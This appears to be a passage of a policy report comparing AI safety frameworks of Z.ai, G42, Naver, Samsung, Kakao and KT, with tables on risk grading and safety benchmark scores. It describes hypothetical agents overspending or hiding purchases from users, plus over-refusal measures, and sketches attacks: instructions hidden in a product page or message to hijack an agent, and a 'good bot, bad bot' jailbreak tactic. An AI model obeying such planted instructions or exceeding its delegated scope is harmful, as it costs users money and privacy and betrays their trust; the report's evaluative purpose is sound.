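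Tse and colleagues' reasoning is sound, but it does not lead to a clear threshold. They weigh where a model is used, who might misuse it and what it can do against society's capacity to absorb the harm. A model crosses the threshold when these three factors together exceed that capacity. The same model could then be acceptable in a country where laboratories must screen orders for synthetic DNA but unacceptable in one without that rule. Published weights are available in both countries at once, and Tse and colleagues do not settle which country's resilience should determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

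They also advise lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones, which saves effort on harmless releases, because such models add little to what criminals can already get. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors can lower standards across an industry, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

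On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments.

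Z.ai argues for publishing the weights because defenders need them. An incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, gives this argument some support. The company used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help because of their guardrails.

The delay was a real restraint. Tse and colleagues present it as an example of staged release and report that Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose for their most capable cyber models. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, but it did not publish a threshold from which outsiders could learn which test result would extend the delay or make it permanent.

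G42's rules would have been much harder for Z.ai to accept. At either of G42's thresholds, a company must make theft of the weights highly unlikely, which it cannot do once it has put them online for anyone to copy. A model with GLM-5.3's abilities might have crossed the cyber threshold, and if it had, Z.ai could not have published it. A company that sells access to its models can adopt such a rule without losing its customers, but one that builds its business on free downloads would have to withhold its best models.

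## Naver's 2026 framework: from the dangers of a model to the safety of a service

Naver earns its money from services such as search, advertising and online shopping, and in 2026 it rebuilt its safety policy around them. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (ASF 2.0) is dated 7 July 2026, and the company presented it the next day at an AI safety forum in Seoul. The framework is based on the view that the harm an AI model does depends on the product it is used in, so a company should assess the product.

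### Why Naver turned to services

Naver gives three reasons for the change. The first is that it has put AI into products people use every day, a strategy it calls On-Service AI. One such product is AI Tab, a conversational search service that recommends products and places and then takes users to shopping and bookings. Park Hye-rim of the Herald Business reported that more than four million people had used it within about two months of its trial launch in April 2026.

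The same model can need different precautions in different products, and Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gives search, shopping and weather as examples. A model that sometimes invents figures might misstate the chance of rain in a weather service, a price in a shopping service, or a drug dose in a health service. A laboratory test of the model would produce one error rate for all three, even though a wrong dose could do more harm than a wrong forecast.

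Naver's second reason is that a service no longer runs on one model. In 2024, a generative AI service typically sent every request to a single large language model. Companies now combine large and small models, some their own and some from other developers, and the combination can fail even if each model works. If a small model that sorts requests misclassifies a medical question as a shopping question, a larger model may work as intended and still respond with a product recommendation. Naver also has little control over models it buys from other companies. It cannot stop those companies from developing a model, but it can decide what the model is allowed to do in its own service.

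The third reason is the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Naver took the top risk category in its new framework from the law's definition of high-impact AI, which depends on how people use a system, not on how powerful it is.

According to Asia Today's *네이버, AI 안전성 체계 ‘ASF 2.0’ 공개…서비스 중심 관리*, Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, told the forum that the problem had grown from making one model safe to designing and running services that combine several models and serve tens of millions of people.

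Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm shows why ordinary faults on this scale deserve attention. In an invented example, if four million people each let an AI agent buy something once a month, the agents make 48 million purchases a year. If one in a thousand is wrong and costs the buyer 50,000 won, the annual loss is 48,000,000 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 2.4 billion won, or about 1.6 million dollars. Naver could check this estimate against refund requests and reduce the loss by changing the service, but it has no comparable records for estimating the chance that a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic.

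### Nine kinds of risk

Naver sorts risks by whom a service might harm and what they might lose. It wants to protect users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem", and it lists three values for each: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Naver names the nine resulting categories without giving examples, so the examples below are this report's own.

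| | Life and physical safety | Economic value | Unjust discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A health service recommends a dangerous dose | An agent orders the wrong product | An assistant shows older users worse offers |
| Members of society | A user gets help in planning an attack | Fraudsters use a service to write fake invoices | A news summary repeats a slur about a minority |
| AI service ecosystem | (unclear) | AI answers copy a publisher's work and take its readers | An agent ignores small sellers for no good reason |

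One cell is unclear because Naver mentions only users and the public when it explains life and physical safety. Naver also doesn't define the ecosystem, though it probably includes merchants and publishers. Privacy is not one of the three values, but it is one of the five AI ethics principles on Naver's website. Naver's separate privacy programme may explain the omission.

Naver has no separate category for harm on a catastrophic scale. Under this scheme, a nerve-agent attack and a delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian would both fit as threats to the lives of members of society. Naver describes the nine categories as a refinement of the misuse risks in ASF Beta, its 2024 framework, but mentions neither weapons nor cyberattacks.

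### How Naver grades a service

Once a team knows which risks to look for, it uses the AI Impact Assessment Matrix to decide how carefully to prepare. The team first checks whether the service belongs to a special domain, a field in which the AI Basic Act treats AI as high-impact. All other services belong to the general domain, where the team also considers how widely people will use the service, because its impact may change as its use expands.

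| Service | Naver's grade | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets safety measures in advance, with the domain's risks in mind |
| General domain, broad use | Notable risk | Sets safety measures in advance, with the range of possible uses in mind |
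| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Sets safety measures, then responds to problems after launch |

A service can launch under any of these grades. For the highest grade, Naver must assess the impact first, but it does not specify a result that would block the launch. Naver says elsewhere in the framework that it uses safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, which implies that a service can fail, but it does not set out those standards or the consequences of failing them. A cautious manager could use the assessment requirement to delay a bad product, but an outsider could not predict which products Naver would delay.

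### Who reviews a service

Naver puts these steps into practice through CHEC 2.0, the Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations. The original CHEC, from 2022, covered only ethics. CHEC 2.0 adds safety, as Naver promised in its 2024 framework. The team responsible for a service works with Naver's AI Safety Center from planning until after launch.

A team adding AI answers to a recipe service, for example, might first list allergic reactions as a risk to users' lives. Because anyone can ask about cooking, the team would treat the service as broad and set its safeguards in advance, perhaps a warning on recipes that contain nuts. It would then test the service with questions about allergies. If users later reported that the service had missed an ingredient with an unfamiliar name, the team would fix the problem and add it to the list of risks for other teams.

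Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab at every stage from design to launch. AI Tab came out in June, so staff were using the new process before Naver published the framework. Lee gives no findings from the review, and it is unclear whether the review changed the product.

Naver has three layers of oversight. The service teams apply the framework, the AI Safety Center and a risk management working group guide them, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decisions, as it did under ASF Beta. Naver founded the AI Safety Center in March 2026 and placed it under its chief corporate responsibility officer. This is an improvement on the Future AI Center, which was also responsible for advancing Naver's technology.

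Naver also says it asks independent outside experts for advice on safety evaluations and important decisions, a role outsiders did not have under ASF Beta. But it does not specify when it must consult them or which findings the center must pass to the board.

### The tools Naver reported in September

On 16 September 2026 Naver published its *AI Safety Progress Report*, which describes how it has applied ASF 2.0. Jeong Seung-won of Newspim, a Korean news agency, describes two new tools. One of them, N-ARTI, divides the risks of AI services into 110 items, so that teams can allow for differences between services while following one company-wide standard. Teams can also use the items to build guardrails that keep a service within preset limits.

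Evaluators use N-ASET, Naver's evaluation toolkit, to score answers for both harmfulness and usability. The usability score matters because a chatbot can avoid harmful answers by refusing almost everything. If an adult asks how much paracetamol is safe to take, refusing is useless and giving a wrong dose is harmful, but a correct dose with a suitable warning should do well on both scores. Edaily's headline gives the number of checks as 10,000.

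The toolkit is more specific than anything in ASF Beta, where Naver named no test for either of its two main risks. It suits harms that appear in a single answer. Evaluators could use it to catch a chatbot that describes how to make a nerve agent, but a harmfulness score wouldn't show how much closer the answer brings an amateur to a working weapon. Measuring that requires something like G42's proposed laboratory trial, run with and without the model. Jeong gives no pass mark for either score and doesn't list the 110 items, so readers can't tell from his account whether any of them concerns weapons.

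The *Progress Report* also describes how Naver tells people they are dealing with AI, with examples from its shopping agent and weather service. This follows from Naver's commitment in ASF 2.0 to give clear notice when users might be harmed by mistaking AI-generated material for the real thing.

### What changed between the two frameworks

| | ASF Beta, June 2024 | ASF 2.0, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
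| What Naver assesses | AI systems, by technical level and purpose | AI services, by field, breadth of use and impact |
| Loss of control | Defined as the severe disempowerment of humanity | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | Includes biochemical weapons | Reworked into nine categories that do not name weapons |
| Timing | Every three months for frontier AI, or when performance rises sixfold | Before and after each launch, at no fixed interval |
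| Special fields | Special purposes, such as biochemistry | Fields of high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act |
| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |
| Working-level body | Future AI Center | Service teams and the AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board's risk management committee | Board's risk management committee |

The change in timing could mean more frequent checks, since Naver intends to keep evaluating a service for as long as it runs. But its new tools all start from a service, so if Naver trained a much more capable model and kept it in the laboratory, there would be nothing to put into the matrix. Naver says that the AI Safety Center examines safety from the model to the service, and that teams developing models must follow ASF 2.0, but it doesn't specify an interval or level of capability at which those teams must test a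 model for danger.

The strictest outcome in ASF Beta was a ban on deployment, and Naver labelled that cell "AI service risk: high" in the Korean text. It kept practically the same label for the top grade in ASF 2.0, but a service with that grade can now launch after an assessment.

The new meaning of "special" affects how the framework treats models that could help someone make weapons. Under ASF Beta, Naver could not release a chemistry model with a high need for guardrails. Under ASF 2.0, the same model would enter the special domain only if its use fell within the law's high-impact category. Otherwise it would be a general service with few users. Naver would then have to set suitable safety measures if it judged the model's impact to be high, and would give it the lowest grade if it judged the impact to be low. Although the number of users is a reasonable guide to how much money a faulty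 shopping service could cost people, it is a poor guide to the danger of a chemistry model, because a single user could be enough to cause the harm.

### A shopping agent that can pay

Naver's shopping agent shows how differently the two frameworks treat an AI system that acts for its users. When someone types "sofa" into the trial version that Naver released in February 2026, the agent asks questions instead of listing products. In an example from The Korea Herald's *Search built Naver. Now AI commerce may define its future*, it infers from browsing patterns that the household has a dog, suggests waterproof, scratch-resistant materials, and then suggests a three-seat sofa for 347,000 won.

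The user can pay in the same conversation, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver to deploy AI agents across platform, backed by record R&D*, and Naver plans to extend the agent to every shopping category by December. A later version might complete purchases by itself, up to a spending limit the user sets.

ASF Beta would class this agent as general-purpose. Naver would release and monitor it unless the need for guardrails was high, in which case Naver would add them before release. This would work well against deliberate abuse. For example, a dishonest seller might hide instructions in a product page that make the agent order twenty sofas, and Naver could withhold the agent until it had fixed the weakness.

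But if the agent chose the wrong sofa, nobody would have misused it, and neither of the main risks in ASF Beta would apply. The scale for loss of control would not help either. Naver can let an agent spend money without training a larger model, so this would not trigger an extra assessment. Even a scheduled assessment could easily overlook an agent that empties someone's bank account, because it would concern the disempowerment of humanity.

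ASF 2.0 covers these ordinary failures much better. Choosing the wrong sofa counts as a loss of economic value for the user, and recommending an unsafe heater counts as a threat to life. Unfairly favouring some of the more than 600,000 merchants on Naver's Smart Store platform would count as harm to the service ecosystem. Because people could use the agent to buy almost anything, Naver would grade its risk as notable and set safeguards before launch. It might require the user to confirm large payments, keep a record of every purchase and make orders easy to cancel.

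However, shopping is unlikely to count as high-impact AI, so the agent would probably stay below the highest grade no matter how much money it handled. Naver would then have to set safeguards, but not carry out the impact assessment that the matrix requires for the top grade. In March, Naver previewed a health agent that suggests a clinic and books an appointment. That agent might get the stricter treatment if its use counts as high-impact under the law, even though a mistaken booking is usually easier to undo than a payment to a fraudulent seller.

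Naver ends ASF 2.0 by observing that agents reason and act on their own within the scope that users delegate, and it promises to examine risks that need a new definition. An agent that goes beyond that scope, for example by exceeding its spending limit or hiding a purchase from its user, is a small case of loss of control that a company can test for.

Naver could, for instance, refuse to launch an agent that overspends even once in 10,000 independent trial purchases. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.03 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.9997^10,000), so a pass would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than about 0.03 per cent. At 48 million purchases a year, that rate would still mean about 14,400 failures, so Naver might want a longer test. ASF 2.0 contains no rule of this kind, though Naver has the staff and tools to write one.

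### Whether ASF 2.0 replaces ASF Beta

Naver does not say in ASF 2.0 whether the 2024 framework still applies, so it is unclear whether Naver must still carry out the quarterly checks for loss of control and respect the "do not deploy" cell.

Most of the evidence suggests that ASF 2.0 replaced the 2024 framework. Lee calls it an updated version, and Park calls it a reorganisation. In August 2026 Naver's web page on AI safety offered only ASF 2.0 for download and mentioned ASF Beta in passing. The two matrices also overlap so much that a team could hardly follow both. The new one might allow a service to launch after an impact assessment while the old one still prohibited its release.

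However, Naver has not taken down the 2024 document. It was still on the company's corporate website in August 2026, and on the website of its CLOVA AI brand in late July. Naver names the AI Safety Center as the document's manager on the cover of the corporate copy, but the center did not exist until March 2026, so someone must have edited the file nearly two years after it was first published. The governance section is unchanged and still puts the Future AI Center in charge of working-level discussion. Naver may regard the old framework as current, or it may have put the new center's name on everything in its archive.

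Jeong also describes ASF 2.0 as covering models' performance and risk level as well as user protection, which suggests that Naver intends to keep managing model risks in some form. Most likely, ASF 2.0 now governs Naver's daily work and the company never formally withdrew ASF Beta. If the two conflicted, employees would have no written rule for deciding which to follow.

According to Asia Today, Naver divided a single performance-based test into context, use case and impact. Song gives good reasons for adding services to the framework, but none of them requires Naver to drop the loss-of-control category. That category achieved little because Naver had attached neither a test nor a consequence to it, but the three-month cycle at least gave someone at the company a date by which to consider that risk.

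The Korean press did not challenge Naver on the omission. Asia Today, Lee, Park and Jeong quote nobody from outside the company. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (Yoo, 2026) comes closest to criticism. Its headline contrasts companies' "self-checks" with outside verification, but the article presents Naver as moving in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are bringing in outside evaluators. Naver plans to work more closely with the Korean government's AI Safety Institute and with researchers at KAIST, Seoul National University and Korea University, but Jeong does not mention them having any power to hold back a service.

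## Samsung's framework for AI on consumer devices

Naver shifted its focus from models to services over two years, whereas Samsung Electronics began with products. Samsung announced its five-page *AI Safety Framework* at the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework describes how the company checks on-device AI, which runs on the chip inside a phone or appliance, so the user's data need not go to a data centre. Samsung wants to protect users' privacy, make its AI reliable and reduce the risk of malicious attacks.

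Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had made similar points at the Seoul summit on the day the governments announced the commitments. Jin Eun-soo (2024) reported in *Samsung to prioritize safe and inclusive AI, says Lee Jae-yong* that he called for a global conversation about minimising AI's misuse and maximising its benefits, and said Samsung planned to make its AI products accessible to all parts of society.

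### From training data to the red team

The framework has two processes. The first, data and model governance, starts before Samsung has a model to test. Staff specify the data they need, assess its quality and risks, monitor how the company acquires it, verify and record it, and then register it. They track each dataset with a data card, a standard form that describes it. Models get similar cards, along with a safety checklist and an assessment of fairness, transparency and accountability, the three principles of Samsung's AI ethics policy.

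Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page updated on 26 June 2026, says the company discards data with content biased by race, gender or age. When checking data, a developer could also remove material that would help someone make a pathogen, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the more durable safeguards. Samsung lists privacy and "other issues" as reasons to check data, but does not mention weapons.

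The second process is safety evaluation and red-teaming. Samsung uses public benchmarks to score each model for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability, and its testers simulate attacks. The work has four phases, illustrated here with a hypothetical phone feature that summarises incoming messages.

| Phase | What Samsung's staff do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Testers and developers agree on threats, goals, scope and resources | They decide to look for offensive summaries and for messages with hidden instructions |
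| Analysis and design | They assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and reference models, and design hostile tests | They write messages that tell the model to reveal a contact's address |
| Evaluation and testing | They compare the model with the reference models and attack it, by hand and automatically, in an isolated environment | The model obeys 4 of 100 hidden instructions, and the testers report this to the developers |
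| Operation and maintenance | Developers choose a remedy, and evaluators plan a re-assessment | The developers retrain the model, and the testers repeat the attack |

Four components support the two processes. Under "model and system", Samsung evaluates models periodically during and after development. The "data platform" keeps training data secure, and "tools" are the technical resources for monitoring and evaluation. "AI governance" covers internal policies on the use of data and models. The AI Strategy Team runs the whole system with other departments and updates it when laws change.

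This is a sensible way to find ordinary faults. Phones that obey hidden instructions in messages could leak many users' private information, and a benchmark for offensive language would miss that weakness. Samsung's testers look for it separately, then check the fix.

### What happens when a model fails

On the five questions, Samsung does worse than Naver did in 2024. It names no catastrophic risk in its framework. The closest it comes is its ethics page, which lists the generative AI risks its red team helps to address: malfunctions, misuse of output, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and "dangerous information". The last could include instructions for making a nerve agent, but it could equally mean unsafe advice about mixing cleaning products.

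Samsung sets no threshold for its benchmark results and does not say which result counts as a pass. It compares its models with reference models, which it says it chooses on the basis of its risk assessment. The choice of reference affects how safe a model appears. For example, a Samsung model that gave toxic replies to 2 per cent of test prompts would look good beside a reference model that did so for 3 per cent, but poor beside one that did so for 1 per cent.

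Samsung describes the kinds of test it uses and the properties they measure, but does not name the benchmarks. Like Naver's tests in 2024, Samsung's do not cover loss of control or help with weapons.

The framework has no condition for stopping development or release. When testers find a weakness, the development team considers remedies "such as retraining models or selecting a more safe model to deploy" and adopts the one it thinks most appropriate. The second remedy lets staff keep a failed model out of a phone, but Samsung does not say what happens if a retrained model fails again or if no safer model can do the job. Samsung also places the remedy in a phase called "operation and maintenance", so it is unclear whether developers must fix the weakness before launch.

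Samsung's rules for parts suppliers and new products are stricter than its AI framework. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2026* sets out a three-strike system for parts suppliers. Samsung warns a supplier after a first quality issue, blocks orders for the item for at least three months after a second, and suspends business with the supplier for at least six months after a third. Samsung also certifies its own new products at each stage of development and releases only those that meet all its criteria for performance, reliability, safety and other factors. A phone whose AI features misbehave might fail that certification, but Samsung does not connect the certification to its AI framework. Its engineers are used to rules that stop a product when it fails a test, so inexperience probably does not explain why Samsung has no such rule for AI models.

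Samsung has changed its account of who decides on AI issues. The earlier *AI Ethics Principles* describe an AI Ethics Council that took important issues to a board committee. The June 2026 web page instead describes an AI Governance Council, drawn from the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the Compliance Team, which reports to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive. The 2026 sustainability report uses the new council's name but still describes the "AI Ethics Council" as sending key issues to the board's Sustainability Committee.

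Both routes may exist, or the report may contain old wording. It matters which is right, because independent directors are better placed than the chief executive's own committee to overrule a chief executive who wants to launch on time. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2025* states that all of the company's independent directors sat on the Sustainability Committee. No outsider checks the assessment of a model on either route.

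The framework does not appear to have changed in 2026. The ethics page still refers readers to it, and Samsung describes the same two processes and four components in its new sustainability report. The only addition is that the tools now support assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights. These assessments are useful for checking features that might discriminate, and they keep the framework within the language of responsible AI.

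### Which Seoul promise Samsung says it kept

Samsung signed both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover severe risks, and the softer Seoul AI Business Pledge, issued the following day. Samsung says on its ethics page that it joined the pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing the AI Safety Framework in Paris. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

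Samsung repeats the web page's account in its 2026 sustainability report. The chapter on AI ethics lists the company's global initiatives from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit onwards and again names only the pledge, which makes it less likely that someone simply confused two documents with similar names. The table of contents of the 2025 sustainability report has no chapter on AI ethics.

Samsung's claim is fair when measured against the pledge. Its red team looks for vulnerabilities and reports them to developers, much as the signatories promised to do. Samsung says less about incidents after launch, which the pledge also covers, but its ethics page describes a system that monitors AI services for bias and intervenes to prevent serious violations.

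Samsung attributes the framework to the pledge, which set no deadline, but the timing fits the frontier commitments better. Samsung and the other signatories of those commitments agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and Samsung released this document by then, under roughly the title the commitments called for. METR's index of company policies lists Samsung's on-device framework separately from the frontier ones.

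Samsung may believe that the commitments do not cover its models, since they apply only to frontier AI. Or it may have found the pledge easier to fulfil and preferred to be judged by it. Its publications do not show which is true. Either way, someone who relied on Samsung's own account would not learn that it had promised to set thresholds for severe risks. If Samsung thinks its models are not frontier AI, it could say so and explain why.

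### The case for a modest framework

The best defence of Samsung's approach is that a phone can run only a small model. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits in a modern phone's memory. One with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes at the same precision. Small models improve, but at any given time they are likely to be much less capable than the largest ones. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon therefore has little reason to use the model on a phone when far more capable ones are available online.

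Samsung tests for the kinds of harm that on-device AI is likely to cause, such as a leaked conversation, an insulting translation or a voice assistant that serves some users worse than others. Its page of ethics principles commits the company to "appropriate risk prevention in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose". By that standard, a laboratory trial with pathogens would not be worth the cost for a product such as a washing machine.

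Samsung maintains a database of sensitive words for Bixby, its voice assistant, covering subjects such as religion, race, crime and emergencies. It adapts its policy to each country's laws and customs, and tests whether Bixby recognises the words. These measures can prevent an assistant from insulting people in a country its designers do not know well, but they would not stop a determined attacker.

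Running AI on the device also protects privacy, because Samsung never receives the data and so cannot lose it. In 2023 Samsung's home appliance division became the first in Korea to receive certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Korean Standards Association grants the certification after checking how a company manages security, fairness, transparency and the quality of data and systems, from planning to disposal.

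That certificate is weaker evidence than it might seem. It covers appliances, not phones, and Samsung received it more than a year before announcing the framework. It also certifies how Samsung manages AI, and a company can meet the standard without testing any of its models for dangerous abilities.

On-device AI also gives a company less control over a model after release. A company that runs a model in its data centre can watch how people use it and switch it off. Once a model is on millions of phones, a skilled user may be able to extract the weights and remove the safeguards, much as with a model published for download. Samsung provides security updates for Galaxy devices for up to seven years and can repair the model on a customer's phone, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has already extracted. This hardly matters for today's small models, but it would if phones came to run models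 as capable as the ones that now worry biosecurity experts. Samsung has not said what it would do then.

### Beyond the device

Samsung already offers AI that a phone could not run on its own. The company said in January 2026 that it would put AI into all its products and services, according to CIO Insider's *Samsung Pledges Privacy-First AI Strategy* (2026). Its "hybrid" design keeps personal data on the device where feasible and uses the cloud selectively, for speed or scale. A cloud model does not have to fit in a phone's memory, so the argument from size does not apply to it. Samsung still presents the framework as being for on-device products. It may use the same tests for cloud models, but it has not published a policy that says so.

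Samsung trains some of the models itself. The *Summary of datasets used in Samsung's generative AI* (2026) says the company uses public, licensed and synthetic data to train generative AI. The summary excludes systems that other companies provide. If one of those companies has signed the Seoul commitments, its framework should cover the model, and Samsung can reasonably rely on it for the gravest risks. Samsung has no other developer to rely on for the models it trains itself. The closer these models are to the frontier, the more the lack of thresholds in Samsung's framework matters. The framework does not tie any rule to a model's size or ability, so the same rules would apply if Samsung trained a much more powerful model.

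Samsung's marketing paper *Empower your enterprise with agentic AI on the new Galaxy S26 Series* (2026) describes agentic AI as AI that "stops waiting for instructions and starts acting on its own", and presents the company's new phones as having it. A toxicity benchmark scores only what a model writes, so it would miss an assistant that sends a confidential file to the wrong person with a polite message. Samsung's red team could test for such actions under the existing four phases, and the framework would be better if Samsung required it to. Naver's shopping agent raises the same problem, and neither company has said how often an agent may exceed its instructions before the company withdraws it.

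Samsung also has a chip division, which makes memory, designs processors and manufactures chips for other companies. In 2024 this division made an operating profit of 15.1 trillion won, compared with 12.4 trillion for the division that sells phones, televisions and appliances. Data centres need memory chips to train and run large models, so Samsung has a stake in the growth of frontier AI even if it never builds a frontier model.

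In the 2025 sustainability report, Samsung treats that growth largely as an environmental matter. Chief executive Jun Young-hyun writes in his opening letter that AI is raising energy use and carbon emissions in data centres. Samsung considered 52 sustainability issues for the report, grouped them into 13 topics and selected the eight most important. These include water, waste, information security and product safety, but not AI safety.

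It would be unfair to count Samsung's chip business as a breach of the Seoul commitments, which cover the models a company develops or deploys, not the parts it sells. A memory maker also has no obvious way to tell whether a customer will use its chips to train a dangerous model. But the chip business makes it harder to regard Samsung as merely an appliance maker that signed commitments meant for other companies.

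## Kakao, KT, SK Telecom and LG: safety testing without the frontier commitments

Four other Korean firms signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge but not the stricter frontier commitments: Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk; the telecoms companies KT and SK Telecom; and LG AI Research, the LG group's laboratory. They promised no thresholds, but they have published more than Samsung about their safety testing, including test questions, scores and comparisons with rival models. Nearly all of these tests measure how a model answers a harmful request, and they give little indication of how much damage someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals.

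### How Kakao clears a service for release

Kakao launched its AI Safety Initiative in 2024, with a set of ethics principles and a cycle in which staff identify risks, assess them and respond. It introduced version 2.0 to deal with AI agents. The new version keeps the cycle and lists five risks, grouped into three types and divided into twelve sub-risks. Each risk has its own test scenarios.

Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, explained the process at the company's developer conference on 13 October 2026. According to Park Seo-rin of ZDNet Korea, his team reviews a planned service and sends its opinion to the developers, who make changes. Once the risk is acceptable, the team reports to the company-wide risk management organisation, which must approve the service before launch.

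Samsung's framework has no such condition for release. But Kim did not define "acceptable" and admitted it is hard to put every service through the process. Kakao therefore also gives its developers guidelines and a safety checklist to reduce risks in advance. It is unclear which services can skip the full review, or whether a powerful new model would go through it before becoming part of a service.

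Kakao's staff used to collect models' answers to benchmark questions and score them by hand. As models and services multiplied, the company built its own evaluation platform. Developers use the results as a reference, so a poor score does not automatically prevent a model's release.

### What a score of 0.70 measures

In 2026 Kakao published the results of one evaluation on this platform. Kakao tested two small language models, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct, about three weeks after releasing them. Jeong gives their overall scores, where higher means safer, alongside those of similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba.

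| Size class | Kakao's Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The questions came from AssurAI, a Korean dataset that Kakao developed with the university KAIST, the Telecommunications Technology Association and others. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 risk factors chosen by experts, including hate speech, fraud, weapons and excessive reliance on AI. Specialists wrote the first tenth of the material by hand, and crowdworkers produced the rest using those examples. Three people independently annotated each item. Some prompts ask a harmful question directly, while others give the model a role to play or steer a long conversation towards a dangerous subject.

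The full dataset has 11,480 items, including prompts for images, video and audio. Kakao used the 9,560 text items and regrouped the 35 factors into five areas: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. A second AI model judged the answers. The smaller Kanana model did much better than its rivals on crime, and the larger one did so on sexual content and child protection and on violations of rights.

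Jeong does not explain how Kakao calculated 0.70. In their trial, Lim and colleagues used a judge model to score answers from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe), and four models averaged between 3.30 and 3.90. If Kakao rescaled the same scores so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1, 0.70 corresponds to 3.8. If it divided them by five, 0.70 corresponds to 3.5. Either would put Kanana-2 within the range of the earlier models, although a different judge might have scored it differently.

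To reduce subjective variation, Kakao used one judge model, which applies the same standard to every answer but can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Lim and colleagues suggest that Meta's Llama scored lowest in their trial because it reasoned about the context of a request more often than it refused outright. A model that refuses bluntly might therefore outscore one that gives a careful and harmless answer. The gap between Kanana-2 and Qwen is large enough to suggest a real difference in behaviour, but the lead of 0.02 over the smaller Gemma is too small to be strong evidence of one.

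The score is an even weaker measure of catastrophic risk, because it combines very different harms. AssurAI has 1,000 items on discrimination and 900 on privacy, while only two of its 35 factors directly concern weapons and warfare. If the overall score is a simple average, a model that gives a working recipe for a nerve agent instead of a perfectly safe answer lowers its score by 1/9,560, or about 0.0001. Roughly 95 such answers would lower the score from 0.70 to 0.69.

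More importantly, AssurAI scores a model's responses rather than its capabilities. A model can get full marks by refusing to discuss nerve agents, regardless of how much chemistry it could explain. Kakao released Kanana-2 openly, so a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing. The danger then depends on the model's capabilities, which are probably limited at 3 billion parameters. Kanana-2's small size is better evidence that it poses no catastrophic risk than its score of 0.70.

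### Testing with the government's institute

Kakao helped build AssurAI and ran the evaluation itself, so an outside check would be useful. On 28 September 2026, Kakao signed an agreement with Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government body, to jointly test its models and agents. The two had tested an earlier model, Kanana-1.5-9.8B, in 2025.

Shim Jae-min of Newspim describes three stages. The institute will first test Kakao's language models before and after release, then test agents and models that handle images and other media. In the last stage, Kakao and the institute will develop testing tools together. Kakao supplies the models, agents and computing infrastructure, while the institute runs the tests and improves the methods.

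Kakao did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but testing by a government institute before release is close to what the signatories agreed to consider. The institute could also use the arrangement to test for dangerous capabilities. But Shim mentions no power to delay a release, and Kakao and the institute will negotiate how much of the results to publish, so the public might never learn of a worrying result.

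### KT and weapons as a kind of content

KT's safety work is closer than Kakao's to the subject of the Seoul commitments. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), written by the company's Responsible AI Center, sorts risks into eleven categories. One is "weaponization", which covers cyberattacks, infrastructure sabotage, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither Samsung's framework nor Naver's current one names these dangers.

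KT's researchers studied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework while designing the categories and noted that it deals with catastrophic risks separately. They concluded from it that they should consider how severe a risk is, but did not adopt its thresholds.

KT grades each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (most harmful), using criteria specific to each category. The scale works for filtering text, but it cannot compare the severity of dangers across categories. A vicious insult can receive a 3 for hate, which is also the highest score that instructions for spreading a pathogen can receive for weaponization.

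KT tested its own model, Mi:dm 2.0-Base, alongside two from LG and one from Meta. It also tried to break their safeguards with about 30,000 hostile prompts, most of them in Korean, using 38 tactics. In one tactic, the attacker asks the model to answer first as a good bot and then as a bad one that ignores the law.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered without excessive refusal | Hostile prompts that succeeded |
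|---|---|---|---|
| KT's Mi:dm 2.0-Base | 92.4% | 86.9% | 36.7% |
| LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B | 88.6% | 100% | 40.2% |
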